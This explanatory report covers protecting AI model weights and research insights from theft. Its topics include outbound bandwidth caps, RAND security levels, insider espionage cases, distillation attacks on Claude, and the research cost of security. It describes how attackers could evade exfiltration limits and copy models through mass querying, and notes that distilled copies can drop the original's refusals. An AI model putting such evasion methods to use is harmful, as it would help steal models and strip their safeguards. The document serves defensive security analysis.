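A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A strict limit on outgoing data could therefore give defenders months rather than hours to notice the theft.

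A chatbot can work under such a limit because text takes up little space. Suppose one group of Larch's chips answers 1,000 users at once, sending each 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token. That comes to 1.6 megabits per second, so Larch could cap the group at 2 megabits per second without its users noticing. At that rate, a thief would need 46 days to copy the weights out.

But a large service runs many copies of its model. If Larch has 100 such groups and an intruder controls all of them, he can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours. Larch would have to limit or monitor the total data leaving all the groups, and a popular service already sends out a great deal of legitimate data.

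A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the copying time and usually reduces the model's quality only a little. He may also find another copy with no limit on it, in a backup or on a research cluster, so even SL2 includes tracking every copy. An intruder with administrator access can change a limit that is only a software setting, so SL4 puts the limit in hardware.

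Someone inside the building may be able to steal the weights without using the network, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. At SL4, guards keep personal devices away from the machines that store the weights, and SL5 adds rules to stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

A patient thief might work within the limit. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions took a median of 122 days to detect, long enough to copy the whole terabyte at 1 megabit per second with a month to spare. A limit on outgoing data is useful only if somebody is watching for a slow, steady transfer.

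The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both may be right about different systems. The limits suit a group of chips that only sends text to customers. They are much more disruptive on a research cluster, where people move huge files all day, or in a service that produces video.

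### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

The same cap does not protect algorithmic insights, because a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 framework to the theft of insights, keeping its five classes of attacker. They list 44 ways to steal insights, six of which are new. The new ones include questioning employees in casual conversation, recruiting former staff or pressing them for information, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These methods would be of little use for stealing a terabyte of model weights.

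Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who use it, many of whom need it to do their jobs. A competitor can also infer some insights about a model's design from its answers and speed.

Several of the methods, such as using exposed passwords, wrong settings and former employees, were feasible even for the weakest attackers. These methods depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. AI tools inside the company are a newer risk. A coding assistant that can read all the code may reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

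The central defence is to divide knowledge into compartments. Suppose Larch has 20 secret projects and every researcher can read about all of them. One dishonest researcher could give away all 20. Limiting each researcher to his own project would reduce that to one. At the second insight level, staff informally limit sensitive work to the teams that need it. The third level adds formal access lists, code names and document labels, and bans personal devices and removable drives.

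The fourth level requires soundproof rooms, shielding against stray radio signals, and strict rules on foreign travel. Staff must take holidays, because irregularities often come to light when the usual person is away, and they may not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's machines. At the fifth level, nobody works on protected insights from home, nobody belongs to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff might live on site.

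Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most experts with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts have more experience with state attacks, but people who have spent their careers in secure buildings may underestimate what a research company would lose by moving into one.

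DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, according to analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The $5.6 million it reported for its V3 model covered only computing for the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't prove that clever methods can replace money, though it is often cited as proof. States and large rivals are therefore the thieves to worry about most, because they already have chips and engineers. A developer also has little reason to guard every idea at the highest level for years, since a rival may discover the same method within weeks, or a better one may replace it.

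### Employees, recorders and false applicants

The best-established public case of an insider taking AI secrets comes from Google. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for two companies based in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

In a newer case that has not reached a verdict, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using a hidden device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, staff found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after investigators think somebody put it there. Cameras allegedly showed the engineer checking behind the television on 5 October,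 and security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day.

Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. A recorder planted only at the end of that month could not have made most of them. Prosecutors say many of the recordings discuss possible trade secrets, that he uploaded at least some files to an online storage service, and that he was often in contact with people linked to the Saudi government. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government and that he gave investigators access to his phone.

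Prosecutors have charged the man suspected of spying on OpenAI only with eavesdropping, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. When they announced the case, they had not publicly shown that any recording reached a foreign government. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond in November and that the trial should begin in January. Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

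Whoever planted it, the recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. It could collect insights from conversations without connecting to OpenAI's network, so no software would have raised an alarm. The obvious defence is to search regularly for unauthorised devices, which RAND includes in its security levels from SL3 upwards.

Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that most of the company's code was in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects outside their own work. Hacktron reached it in July. The repository was so large and tangled that an intruder might once have struggled to navigate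 it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. It also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the sources said it had not done before. In August, according to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Both accounts may be accurate but describe the company at different times.

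Claims that spies are already inside the developers need more care. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He showed the memo to some board members after a hacker broke into OpenAI that year. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Aschenbrenner's warning about how much an ordinary account could reveal was reasonable, but it was not evidence that a Chinese spy had such an account.

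In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic says that it has been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that states or competitors might pressure people after they join. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in such documents, and an applicant using a false name may want a salary more than secrets. But Anthropic says that such people have already targeted it, which is more than a general warning.

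AI companies are now hiring former spies and counterintelligence officers. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and tents. A former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' service runs OpenAI's corporate security, and a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI group works.

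These people know how a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer, which few software companies do. But their methods may make a company less pleasant to work for, and a researcher who feels watched can legally take his insights to a competitor.

### What the developers say they protect against

Outsiders cannot tell from a list of hires which class of attacker a company would stop. OpenAI told Reuters that its security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Taken literally, that claim covers all five of RAND's attacker classes, but a company can defend itself against a state without being able to keep it out.

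In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for its model Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures should protect the weights from criminal groups and most other attackers, but were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, minus protection against the most difficult insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on which dangerous ability a model had.

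The three statements are hard to compare because OpenAI names the attackers it defends against, Anthropic named those it expected to stop, and Google recommended security levels for models that reach certain thresholds. The two from 2025 may also be out of date, since developers often revise such policies. Anthropic's was the most useful to an outsider because the company admitted what its measures would not do.

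A customer or government could ask a developer for the results of a security test. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) includes test attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design, and SL4 includes repeated attempts to steal the weights. The developer could publish which class of attacker the testers imitated and how far they got, while keeping the flaws they found secret.

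### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can try to reproduce its capabilities with a distillation attack. Developers also use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. It counted about 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 accounts. These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to those companies. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about distillation attacks.

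The average account in Anthropic's count had fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. SL3 includes a limit on how often one set of credentials can query a model, but a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would hardly have affected this campaign. A developer has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, activity at the same times, or questions that together cover a subject far more systematically than any real customer's would.

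Some honest customers look like attackers. A university testing a model's knowledge of chemistry sends thousands of orderly questions, and a company that resells access may have many users behind one payment card. A developer that blocks every suspicious pattern will lose paying customers, but if it waits until it is certain, the rival may already have what it needs. Stolen keys, like those taken from OpenCode, make detection harder.

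A limit on outgoing data does not help either. If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would total about 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the terabyte in the earlier example, and they would leave as part of normal service. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $240,000, compared with the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4.

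That comparison makes distillation look more attractive than it is, because the rival gets only the model's answers. It still needs a capable model of its own and the chips and engineers to train it. That model will improve most on the kinds of task the rival asked about, and may remain weak at others. The answers also contain the original model's mistakes, and they usually do not reveal how its developer built it. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the original's abilities at once, including those nobody thought to ask about.

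Distillation can still save a follower a lot of time. A student model can learn more from another model's written reasoning than from its final answers alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped DeepSeek compete with American models at lower cost. A developer can make copying less useful by showing users only a summary of the reasoning, but then honest users cannot check the steps.

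The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. If a rival collects only useful answers, the copy has no examples of refusals to learn from, so the rival would have to add its own safety training. If the rival then releases the copy's weights publicly, anyone who downloads them can use the abilities it has acquired without the first developer's restrictions.

RAND distinguishes distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out its weights. Several of RAND's measures are meant to limit what the outputs reveal. At SL5, for example, the model always takes the same time to answer, so that nobody can learn about its inner workings from response times. Such measures can do little against distillation, which uses the same answers that customers pay for.

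### What security costs in research time

Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival, and a set of security measures would slow its research by 20 per cent. Over a year, it would lose 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole six-month lead, the measures would protect more of the lead, on average, than they use up only if they reduced the chance of a theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. If they slowed research by only 5 per cent, the threshold would be 10 points.

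By this reasoning, Larch should adopt the cheap measures at once and consider the expensive ones carefully. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view of their own five-level scale. The first two levels cost little, the third has a noticeable cost but would leave a company recognisable, and the top two would change how researchers work. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were very expensive and necessary against states, but disagreed about whether particular secrets justified them.

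Guarding insights probably slows research more than guarding weights does, because researchers can run experiments through a restricted program without seeing the weights, but they cannot build on ideas they have not heard of. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts good staff and leads to discoveries. A developer may therefore reasonably choose a higher security level for its weights than for most of its insights, and keep the strictest compartments for a few methods that a well-equipped rival could use immediately.

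Larch's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a state steals a model that can find zero-days, hospitals and power companies may suffer far more than the developer does, and they have no say in how much it spends on security. A company that considers only its own lead will therefore tend to spend too little. This is the best argument for governments to set a minimum level of security or pay for part of it, especially at SL5, where developers would probably need their help anyway.

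Secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers can take years to arrange. A developer that waits until its model is dangerous enough to need them will have to choose between holding the model back and running it with weaker protection.
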